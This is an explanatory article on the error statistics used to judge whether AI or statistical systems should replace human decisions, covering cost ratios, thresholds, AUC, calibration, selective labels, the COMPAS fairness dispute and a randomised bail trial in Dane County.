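# Which error statistics should decide whether AI replaces human judgment

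## Error rates, costs and the comparison with a human

Courts, hospitals, banks, insurers, online platforms and benefits agencies make large numbers of yes-or-no decisions about people. A judge detains or releases a defendant, a radiologist recalls a patient for another scan or sends her home, and a lender grants or refuses a loan. Organisations now leave some of these decisions to statistical and AI systems, and test other systems against the people who still make them. A replacement decision is the choice to let an AI system decide a class of cases that a person now decides. The comparator is the existing human process, including its errors, checks and appeals.

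The usual argument for replacement is that the system makes fewer mistakes. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) note in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* that organisations often introduce predictive models for this reason, and that regulatory frameworks have called for explicit comparisons with the status quo. But "fewer mistakes" can refer to several statistics, which can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. A system can also make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still do more harm, because its mistakes are more serious.

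### The error table

In this section, a case is flagged if the outcome is detention, recall, refusal or removal, and positive if the condition that would justify flagging it is present. Every case therefore falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is flagged and whether it is positive.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Condition present | True positive | False negative |
| Condition absent | False positive | True negative |

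A false positive is a case that wrongly receives the flagged outcome. A false negative is a case that should have received it but did not. Which outcome counts as positive is a convention, and authors differ. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), "positive" means good for the person concerned, so releasing a defendant is a positive decision. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, in an article on human review of AI decisions, counts a loan to a likely defaulter as a false positive. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, instead uses the term for refusing someone who would have repaid, which is correct when refusal is the flagged outcome. The "false positive rates" of two lending studies may therefore measure opposite mistakes.

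The common error rates differ mainly in what they divide by. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the decision-maker got right, and the base rate is the share of all cases that are positive, meaning that the condition is present. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the decision-maker flagged, and the false negative rate is the share missed, so the two add up to 100%. Specificity is the share of negative cases left unflagged, and the false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged, so these also add up to 100%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive.

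People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flagged cases that are false, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. The two can differ greatly when the condition is rare. Suppose a test has a false positive rate of 5% and never misses a sick person. If 400 of 1,000 people are sick, it flags those 400 and 30 healthy people, so its precision, the share of flagged people who are sick, is 93%. If the base rate is only 20 in 1,000, the same test flags those 20 and 49 healthy people, and its precision is 29%.

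### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases are positive, and that two systems decide all of them.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 10 | 60 |
| False positives | 90 | 40 |
| True positives | 90 | 40 |
| True negatives | 810 | 860 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 95.6% |
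| False positive rate | 10% | 4.4% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |

Each system makes 100 mistakes, and half of its flags are wrong. The two therefore have the same accuracy and precision, although A finds 90 of the 100 positive cases and B finds 40. A rule that flags nobody would also be 90% accurate here. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, likewise points out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

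To choose between A and B, someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, set the loss from one false negative at 1 and express the loss from one false positive relative to it. That relative loss is the cost ratio, written r below. If correct decisions cost nothing, then

expected loss = false negatives + r × false positives.

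System A has a loss of 10 + 90r and system B a loss of 60 + 40r. If a false positive is a fifth as bad as a false negative, A loses 28 and B loses 68. If a false positive is three times as bad, A loses 280 and B loses 180. The ranking flips where the two losses are equal:

10 + 90r = 60 + 40r, so 50r = 50 and r = 1.

This is the break-even cost ratio. For any two systems that trade one kind of error for the other,

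break-even r = (false negatives of B − false negatives of A) ÷ (false positives of A − false positives of B).

The numerator is the number of extra positive cases that B misses, and the denominator is the number of extra people that A wrongly flags. A does less harm when the cost ratio is below the break-even ratio, and B does less harm when it is above. If one system makes fewer errors of both kinds, there is no break-even ratio, and that system does less harm at every cost ratio.

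Two systems with equal accuracy always break even at a ratio of 1. When accuracy differs, the more accurate system can still do more harm. Suppose system A is the human process, and a machine makes 70 false negatives and 10 false positives on the same cases. The machine is 92% accurate and the human is 90% accurate. The break-even ratio is (70 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 0.75, so the less accurate human does less harm whenever a false positive is less than three quarters as bad as a false negative. Many real decisions meet this condition. In an example from Debevoise & Plimpton, a dermatologist and a machine each classify moles with 90% accuracy but make different mistakes. A clinic that takes a biopsy whenever either of them suspects cancer will make more errors in total than the dermatologist alone, but its patients will be better off because an unneeded biopsy is minor compared with a missed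 cancer.

A third option is to flag nobody. In the worked example, this leaves 100 false negatives and no false positives, a loss of 100. That is less than B's loss whenever r is above 1, which is exactly the range in which B beats A, so B is never the best of the three choices. Comparing only a human and a machine may not show that both would do worse than a blanket rule. Net benefit, a statistic common in medicine, exists partly to detect this.

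Accuracy is expected loss with the cost ratio fixed at 1. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) set out this equivalence in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* and note that in criminal sentencing, maximising accuracy means treating a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, including FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. Researchers at the third, a health conference, favoured the AUC, which does not require a fixed threshold.

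### Thresholds, AUC and calibration

Many systems produce a probability, such as a 35% chance of default, and someone must then choose the threshold at or above which a case is flagged. The cost ratio, r, determines the best threshold. If a case has probability p of being positive, flagging it has an expected loss of r × (1 − p), and leaving it alone has an expected loss of p. Flagging is therefore better when p exceeds r ÷ (1 + r). With equal costs, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 20% if a false positive is a quarter as bad as a false negative, and rises to 90% if a false positive is nine times as bad. Lowering the threshold catches more positive cases but wrongly flags more negative ones, so systems A and B could be the same model with different thresholds.

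Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the choice of threshold as a normative matter that data alone cannot settle, and they interpret some of the disagreement among judges as a difference in thresholds. A severe judge may be as good at predicting as a lenient one but accept more needless detention to release fewer people who go on to offend.

Researchers often use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge a model before anyone has picked a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. When every positive case is paired with every negative case, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the positive case has the higher score, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six instruments that American courts use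 before trial.

The AUC still involves weighing one kind of error against the other. It averages performance over many thresholds, with weights that come from the model's own scores. Flores and colleagues, following earlier work by the statistician David Hand, object that the relative importance of a missed cancer and a false alarm then depends on the model, when the decision-maker should set it. The AUC also can't be calculated for a person who answers only yes or no, because that person has one false positive rate and one sensitivity, which give a single point on the plot instead of a curve.

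AUC does not measure calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 10% of the cases it gives a 10% probability turn out positive, and likewise at other scores. Dividing every score by ten would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged, because the order of the cases stays the same. The threshold formula above works only for calibrated scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) therefore recommends evaluating AUC and calibration separately, but according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies of criminal risk instruments report calibration.

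### The human process needs its own table

None of these numbers can justify replacing human judgment if they are measured only for the machine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people tend to confuse: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than an unaided human, and whether human decisions improve when the human sees its advice. A tool can predict well and still do worse than judges. It can also outperform judges when tested alone but leave court decisions unchanged because judges ignore its advice.

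The human's error table has to come from the same cases as the machine's. If a hospital sends its hard scans to senior doctors and its easy ones to a machine, the machine's error rate may be lower because its scans were easier. Using the same cases also simplifies the arithmetic. The human and the machine incur the same loss whenever they make the same decision, right or wrong, so only their disagreements can affect the difference in loss. Guerdan and colleagues use this to narrow the uncertainty in such comparisons.

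Comparing an algorithm with the average human can mislead. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, studied doctors who assessed the risk of an adverse pregnancy outcome in a free Chinese programme of checkups for couples planning a child. Among doctors with at least 300 diagnoses, the false positive rate averaged 23.6% with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points; some doctors flagged almost everyone and others almost no one. If doctors are equally well informed but use different thresholds, their results lie at different points on the same curve of sensitivity against false positive rate. Because the curve bends, the average of those points lies below it, so a machine can appear to beat "the doctors" even when each doctor is as well informed as the machine.

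Feng and colleagues therefore compared the model with each doctor separately and allowed for the small number of cases per doctor. The model outperformed 46.1% of the doctors. Replacing those doctors with the model and keeping the rest raised overall sensitivity by 46.6% and cut the false positive rate by 10.1% on held-out test data. The method assumes that each doctor weighs the two kinds of error the same way for every patient, which is a strong assumption.

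Human decisions can also serve aims that the table does not record. A judge may imprison someone as punishment, without predicting whether they will reoffend, so an analyst who scores the sentence as a failed forecast misinterprets it.

### Selective labels

Filling in the table requires knowing what was true in each case, but often the decision itself prevents anyone from finding out. A lender, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave this problem its name.

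Suppose the lender's staff decide as system B does, with default as the condition they look for. Their records show 80 applications refused and 920 loans granted, of which 60 defaulted and so were false negatives. The records don't show how many of the 80 refused applicants would have defaulted, so the true positive and false positive cells are both empty. The staff's accuracy could be anywhere from 86%, if all 80 would have repaid, to 94%, if all 80 would have defaulted. The base rate of default could be anywhere from 6% to 14%.

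D'Amour, a researcher at Google DeepMind, met this problem as a graduate student while advising a company on small loans. He could check the AI system's decision when it refused a loan that the officers had made, because repayment data existed, but not when it approved a loan that they had refused. Suppose a machine would approve 50 of the 80 refused applicants above. If all 50 would default, the machine adds 50 false negatives and its loss is 50 higher than the staff's. If all 50 would repay, the machine avoids 50 of the staff's false positives and its loss is 50r lower. The records are consistent with either result and anything in between, so a machine meant to reverse wrongful refusals is the hardest kind to evaluate from past data.

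Bail works the same way, since a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date or to offend in the community. In medical testing, the false negatives are missing instead, because doctors learn the disease status only of the patients they test and the missed cases are among those they did not. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) emphasises that the problem arises wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out.

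Researchers have partial remedies. Some compare strict and lenient decision-makers who receive similar cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead provide AI advice in a random subset of cases. They can then tell whether the advice changes the expected loss of human decisions, but they can only place limits on how well the AI would do alone if it replaced the human. Observed outcomes are also imperfect, since studies of reoffending usually count new arrests or convictions, and many crimes lead to neither.

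### What an error count leaves out

Even a complete table gives every false positive the same weight. The cost ratio can in principle reflect anything that makes a mistake bad, but in practice an analyst picks one ratio for a whole class of cases and applies it to both the human and the machine. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) allows costs to differ from one misclassified case to the next. For example, a firm trying to predict which customers will leave loses more by missing some customers than others. A human's false positives may also differ in kind from a machine's. An error count omits four properties of a mistake that matter especially here.

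The seriousness of an error depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. An error is recoverable if someone can find and undo it before it does most of its harm. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a proposal for classifying the actions of AI agents, gives two examples: a saved copy may restore a private file after a bad edit, but people may remember a public message after it is deleted. Similarly, a bank that wrongly blocks a card can usually unblock it after a phone call, but nobody can give back a week spent in jail. Some governments already grade automated decisions on this basis. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* graded effects on a scale from "reversible and brief" to "irreversible and perpetual".

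Label severity is the seriousness of the label a decision gives a person. A shop assistant who wrongly stops a customer at the door can explain that a security tag seems to be still attached or accuse the customer of stealing the coat. The mistake is the same either way, but the accusation is more severe. Institutions' labels also range in severity, from "needs another scan" to "committed fraud", yet an error table records each of these, when wrong, as one false positive. Severity is distinct from reversibility, since an agency can withdraw an accusation of fraud after the person's employer has heard it.

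Mistakes also differ in whom they harm. The city loses a fine when a parking warden overlooks a badly parked car, while a driver has to pay one when the warden tickets a properly parked car. D'Amour observes that in lending, the errors that show up in the data mostly hurt the lender, while the hidden ones mostly hurt the applicant. The lender normally sets the threshold, so it chooses the cost ratio between the two errors but bears only its own losses. Group fairness criteria are meant to measure whether the same number of false positives is spread across a population or concentrated in one part of it.

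Finally, the harm an error does depends partly on whether the person affected can appeal. A parking ticket comes with an address to write to, but a job applicant whose form a filter has discarded unread may never learn that there was a decision to dispute. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contesting a decision as demanding a remedy, such as a review, a correction or a fresh run of the procedure. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), most disputes over algorithmic decisions never reach a court and end in negotiation between the individual and the decision-maker. Much therefore depends on whether there is someone to negotiate with. Appeals can reduce the harm left after correction to well below what the raw error count suggests, but they mostly correct wrongful flags, because people who have wrongly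 escaped a flag have little reason to complain.

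## How COMPAS's errors fell on Black and white defendants

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial tool that scores American criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Courts use the scores as advice, for instance when deciding whether to release someone before trial. Although the tool does not take race as an input, journalists and the company that makes it disagreed in 2016 over whether it was biased against Black defendants. Both sides had largely correct figures, but they used different statistics, and COMPAS could not do well on both.

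### The 2016 analysis

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the data and method behind the accusation. Reporters at the news organisation obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They then searched court records, by name and date of birth, for new arrests within two years. They chose that period because Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, had written in its practitioners' guide that the score predicts a new offence within that time. They did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court hearing. When they checked 400 random cases, they found errors in matching scores to court records in 3.75% of them.

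The reporters based their error table on the 7,214 people they could follow for two years. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters grouped medium with high, so in this section a flagged defendant is one who scored 5 or more. A false positive is a flagged defendant with no new arrest within two years, and a false negative is an unflagged defendant who had one.

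| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positives | 805 | 349 |
| False negatives | 532 | 461 |
| True negatives | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it missed white defendants far more often. Accuracy was 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants, which barely reflects these differences. When the reporters counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rate was still higher for Black defendants, at 16% compared with 5%. COMPAS's separate score for violent offending had false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for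 white defendants, and only about one in five of those it flagged in either group had a new arrest for a violent crime.

A false positive here is a wrong score, which a judge may or may not have acted on. *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 article on regulation, describes ProPublica's result as more white reoffenders receiving lighter sentences or parole. But ProPublica had removed the parole and probation assessments, and its error table compares scores with later arrests, not with court decisions.

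Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in the two-year files, which inflates the base rates and the precision. The mistake should have little effect on the false positive rate, which is calculated only among people with no new arrest, or on the false negative rate, which is calculated only among people with one.

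### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered that false positive and false negative rates were the wrong test of bias. As Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) recount in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, the company instead compared how often Black and white defendants with the same result were arrested again. Among flagged defendants, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest. Among unflagged defendants, 65% of Black and 71% of white defendants had none. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern at single scores. Among defendants with a score of 7, 61% of Black and 60% of white defendants reoffended.

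One side's test, equalized odds, requires the false positive rate to be the same in every group, and likewise the false negative rate. The other side's test, predictive parity, requires precision to be the same in every group, so that people who are flagged are equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to. Calibration by group is a stricter version of predictive parity that requires each score to correspond to the same reoffending rate in every group. COMPAS came close to predictive parity and calibration by race, but missed equalized odds by a wide margin.

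COMPAS does worse on Northpointe's preferred test when the groups are men and women rather than Black and white defendants. In Broward County, fewer than half of the women who scored 7 reoffended, against more than 60% of the men, according to Corbett-Davies and Goel. A judge who assumed that a 7 meant the same risk for both sexes would have been too hard on women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

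### Why COMPAS could not pass both tests

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gap in error rates followed from the equal precision. Take a group of N people of whom a share p reoffend, and write PPV (positive predictive value) for precision, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. The tool flags all the reoffenders except those it misses, so

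true positives = N × p × (1 − FNR).

Out of every 100 flags, 100 × PPV are right and the rest are wrong. The number of false positives for each true positive is therefore (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, and

false positives = N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.

The false positive rate divides this by the number of people who do not reoffend, which is N × (1 − p). N cancels, leaving

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR).

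Suppose that in two groups a flag is right 60% of the time and the tool misses 35% of reoffenders. The false positive rate is the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders, times the ratio of wrong flags to right ones, times the share of reoffenders flagged. If half of the first group reoffend, that is 1 × 0.667 × 0.65, or about 43%. If 40% of the second group reoffend, the first ratio falls to 0.667 and the false positive rate to about 29%. People who would not have reoffended are therefore much more likely to be flagged in the first group, even though flags are equally accurate in both.

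A designer can choose which statistics differ between the groups but cannot make them all equal. In the table below, the base rates stay at 50% and 40% while different pairs of statistics are set equal.

| Equal in both groups | Result at a base rate of 50% | Result at a base rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Precision 60%, false negative rate 35% | False positive rate 43% | False positive rate 29% |
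| Precision 60%, false positive rate 32% | False negative rate 52% | False negative rate 28% |
| False positive rate 35%, false negative rate 35% | Precision 65% | Precision 55% |

The actual gap in false positive rates in Broward County, 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, was wider than in the first row because the false negative rates also differed. Chouldechova found an imbalance in error rates at every cutoff she examined, including the higher ones that critics of the original analysis preferred.

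Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for risk scores that have not been converted into flags. It concerns three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who will reoffend have the same average score in each group, and so do people who will not. Scores can meet all three only if they predict perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. With perfect prediction, every reoffender scores 100% and everyone else 0%. With equal base rates, one solution is to give everybody the same score, but that doesn't distinguish who is more likely to reoffend. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, because scores that nearly satisfy all three require nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

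Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy the conditions but do not guarantee it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk, one of which had more high-risk people. Applying a single threshold to both produced a higher false positive rate in that group.

Neither proof depends on how the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem applies equally to a system of human decision-makers.

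### Which equality to ask for

The case for equal error rates is that people who would not have reoffended have done nothing to deserve a higher score than similar people in another group. Chouldechova shows that if a flag leads to a harsher penalty, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate are penalized more on average, by the added penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If each flag in Broward County had added 30 days in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would have spent about six more days there, on average, than their white counterparts. If a flag leads to help, the same gap may benefit the group flagged more often.

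Corbett-Davies and Goel object that the false positive rate depends heavily on who else is in the group. Suppose prosecutors begin to pursue minor drug offences, mostly against Black people who pose little risk of violence, and judges release them all before trial. The new defendants enlarge the pool of Black non-reoffenders without adding false positives. Adding 500 of them to the table above would cut the Black false positive rate from 45% to 35%, although the 805 false positives already in the table would be no better off and 500 more people would have been arrested. A designer can also lower the rate by making predictions worse. In one exercise with the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk estimates for Black defendants until the false positive rates matched, which reduced the AUC for that group to 0.57, barely better than chance.

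Northpointe's position that a score should mean the same for everyone has a practical basis. If a 7 meant a 40% risk for one group and 60% for another, a judge would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race. But equal meaning alone is a weak protection. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a court that detains anyone with a risk above 30%, in a place where 20% of each race reoffend. The designer gives Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, and gives every white defendant 20%. All the scores are calibrated, but the court detains only Black defendants. Banks did something similar with redlining when they judged applicants by neighbourhood and ignored the finances of creditworthy Black borrowers.

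Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone, set by social cost. In their pretrial example, the threshold is the cost of detaining someone divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the threshold is 25%. A false positive is then a third as bad as a false negative, because detaining someone who would have offended also has a cost. Moving the threshold for one group means detaining some people while releasing others who are more dangerous.

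Corbett-Davies and colleagues used data on 3,377 Broward defendants to estimate how equalising false positive rates would affect violent crime, measured by new arrests. Among defendants who were not later arrested for a violent crime, a rule that detained the riskiest 30% of all defendants at a single threshold would have detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Equalising those rates while detaining the same number of people would have raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people detained would have been released under the single threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that much violent crime happens within communities, so Black communities might bear much of the harm from a threshold that is too lenient for Black defendants.

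This is a serious argument against equal error rates as a fixed rule, but it depends on the cost ratio being the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm than detaining white ones, which could justify separate thresholds. The cost ratio is also hard to estimate. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive, which means a cost ratio of 0.38 or less. In the full Broward table, flagging everybody would have removed 1,216 false negatives and added 2,681 false positives, which does less harm overall if the cost ratio is below 0.45. By those estimates, flagging every defendant in the county would have done less harm than using COMPAS. Few people would accept that if a flag meant jail, so either the estimates or the cutoff must be wrong for that use.

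### A judge whose error rates nobody knows

ProPublica's table doesn't include judges' error rates. Court records could not have fully supplied them, because they don't show whether the defendants judges detained would have reoffended if released (the selective labels problem). A county that wanted to replace its judges with COMPAS would know COMPAS's error rates for each group but not its judges'.

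Requiring equal error rates would rule out COMPAS, and probably the judges too. If base rates differ and a judge's detentions are equally precise for both groups, then by Chouldechova's identity the judge's error rates are also unequal. A gap of 21 percentage points in COMPAS's false positive rates is therefore no reason to keep a judge whose gap could be 10 points or 40. False positive rates become useful when the county compares them to see whether each group's rate would rise or fall after the switch.

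Predictive parity is easier to check for a judge's decisions, but only half of it can be checked. The county can see how many released defendants of each race had a new arrest, but not how many detained defendants would have had one. Parity also doesn't limit the number of mistakes. A machine whose flags are right 60% of the time in both groups could detain twice as many harmless people as the judge did.

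The single threshold has an advantage here because a county can set the machine's threshold openly and inspect it, whereas researchers have to infer a judge's threshold from the results. But a uniform threshold is only as good as the risk estimates it is applied to. A judge who knows things that the records omit could do less harm than the machine, even with an uneven threshold. To find out, the county would need the judge's false positives and false negatives in each group, which studies of real bail decisions try to estimate.

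Under any of the three positions, the machine's figures alone are not enough to decide whether it should replace human judgment. Comparing error rates across groups comes closest to showing who bears the harm, but the threshold argument explains why forcing those rates to be equal can increase that harm. The decision should depend on how replacing human judgment would change false positives and false negatives for each group.

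### Untrained people against COMPAS

Laboratory studies avoid the problem of missing outcomes by asking people to predict cases whose outcomes are already known. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College paid 400 people online to read short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants each and predict who would reoffend within two years. The descriptions gave each defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier adult and juvenile offences. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

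Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) adds that a defendant's age and number of prior convictions were enough to match COMPAS, which collects more than a hundred pieces of information. The *Official Response to Science Advances* from equivant (Northpointe's new trading name) calls that comparison misleading and says that most of the 137 items the study counted measure a defendant's needs and play no part in predicting risk. This objection does not explain why two facts did as well as COMPAS.

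After each prediction, the participants learned whether it was right, which is feedback judges rarely get. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 people and four sets of cases, and gave this feedback only to a random part of the group. On the original cases, their results were similar to Dressel and Farid's. Participants were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, while COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

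The results changed when the outcome was rarer. Only 11% of defendants in the second set had a new arrest for a violent crime. COMPAS was correct for 89% of the defendants in this set, participants with feedback for 83%, and participants without it for 60%. Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told everyone the base rate, but participants without feedback kept overestimating the risk. Those with feedback saw that most cases ended without an arrest and became less ready to predict one. In the original study the base rate was 48%, close to an even split, so feedback had little overestimation to correct.

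The kind of mistake matters as much as the number. People without feedback were wrong in 40 of every 100 cases. At most 11 of those mistakes could have been missed offenders, so at least 29 were false positives. If judges have the same tendency, they could detain many people needlessly when they decide unaided and the feared crime is rare. COMPAS was 89% accurate, but predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would have been about as accurate.

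Lin and colleagues therefore also compared rankings by risk, where answering "no" for everyone gives no advantage. They used cases from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), another widely used risk tool, and gave some participants ten more facts about each person, such as work and drug use. In one set of people on probation, the half that participants ranked riskiest included 58% of those who later went back to prison. The figure was 74% when the LSI-R did the ranking and 80% when the researchers' own statistical model did. Participants mostly failed to make good use of the extra facts, unlike the statistical model.

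These experiments weaken the claim that anyone can match a risk tool, but they don't measure how well judges predict. The participants were laypeople, and every fact they read was relevant, while a judge also hears lawyers, reads police reports and sees the defendant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the tidy descriptions make people look better at prediction than they are. They also report that people in such experiments sometimes matched the algorithms and sometimes did worse, both on accuracy and on fairness between groups. The feedback result also suggests an alternative to replacing judges. Lin and colleagues propose that courts could ask judges to record their risk estimates and later tell them the outcomes, although they expect this to correct overprediction more easily than poor ranking.

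### New arrests as a measure of reoffending

All the figures so far count a new arrest, or in one case a return to prison, as a new crime. But many crimes lead to no arrest, and police sometimes arrest innocent people. Corbett-Davies and Goel also note that Black and white people who commit the same offence often face different chances of arrest and conviction, particularly for minor offences such as drug use. A tool that learns from arrests can therefore overstate the risk of the more heavily policed group, and the data researchers use to check it will contain the same distortion.

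This especially threatens Northpointe's defence. Suppose that police arrested 200 of the 1,369 Black true positives in Broward County for conduct they would have overlooked in white defendants. Counting those 200 as false positives would cut the precision of a flag for Black defendants from 63% to 54%, below the 59% for white defendants, and raise their false positive rate from 45% to 50%. The scores would no longer mean the same thing for both groups. Nobody knows the true number, and unrecorded crimes would push some figures the other way, so the equality that Northpointe reported applies only to arrests.

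Researchers have tried other outcomes. Corbett-Davies and Goel favour arrests for violent crime, which they consider less prone to this bias. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* (2025) used new convictions within three years to avoid the biases in arrest data. A conviction requires more proof than an arrest, but it still depends on whom the police arrested. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, in their 2026 review, place more trust in outcomes such as failure to appear in court, which the court observes directly. Such outcomes are useful for bail decisions but reveal little about danger to the public.

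With that caution, their review concludes that risk tools have some predictive power, but that the evidence is too weak to show which tools are most reliable or how well they would work outside the places that tested them. Among larger studies of sentencing tools, AUC values ran from 0.57 to 0.75. For COMPAS, ProPublica calculated a similar ranking measure of 0.64 in Broward County, and an earlier Northpointe study reported 0.68, both below the 0.70 that the company described as satisfactory. A review of 11 studies of pretrial tools found broadly similar validity across racial groups, though three reported lower validity for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that this finding relies on predictive parity, and that equalized odds might have given a different answer. They also find mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older formulas, possibly because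 the usual inputs, such as age and criminal history, are few and simple.

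## Judges and a risk score compared on bail decisions

Experiments with untrained volunteers cannot show whether a risk score would do better than a judge at a real bail hearing. Studies of real hearings again face the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues partly worked around this with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and found that decisions based on the score alone would have been harsher than the judge's. An earlier study of New York City, using a different tool and different methods, found that a machine could do much better than judges.

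### The trial in Dane County

At the first hearing after an arrest, a Dane County judge can release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or set cash bail, which the person must deposit with the court to go free. This section treats cash bail as the flagged outcome, so a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond, and a false negative is a signature bond for someone who then commits one. As with COMPAS, the data show arrests, which are an imperfect record of crimes. Some people pay cash bail and go free, and some people with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration or other authorities ask for them to be held.

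The risk score, called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates the risks of missing a court date and committing a new crime on separate six-level scales, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these with other information, such as the county's resources, to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail.

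The researchers calculated the recommendation in all 1,891 cases but showed it to the judge in a randomly chosen half. An October 2024 version of the paper gives the counts.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and score both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, score cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, score a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
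| Judge and score both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

The judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases in each group, while the score recommended it in 36%. These interim data cover about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate their method, not as the trial's final result.

### How the trial measures a difference without the error rates

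Court records show who committed a new crime after release, so the judge's false negatives can be counted. But nobody knows how the people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so the number of false positives is unknown. The judge's total loss is therefore also unknown, with or without the score. The trial can still measure the difference between the loss with the score and the loss without it.

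Consider everyone who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. The judge gives each of them either a signature bond, which is a true negative, or cash bail, which is a false positive. Random assignment makes the share of such people the same in both groups, apart from chance. If the judge produces more true negatives with the score than without it, there must be exactly that many fewer false positives. With r again standing for the cost ratio, this gives

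change in loss = change in false negatives − r × change in true negatives.

Both terms on the right come from people the judge released, so the records contain all the data needed. An invented example shows why the hidden number drops out of the calculation.

| Per 1,000 cases | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new crime | 170 | 160 |
| Released, no new crime | 580 | 585 |
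| Cash bail, behaviour on release unknown | 250 | 255 |

Suppose that 100 of the 250 people who got cash bail without the score would have committed a new crime if released. The judge then made 150 false positives without the score and 145 with it. If the number was 200 instead of 100, the judge made 50 false positives without the score and 45 with it. The score prevents five false positives in either case, and also prevents ten false negatives.

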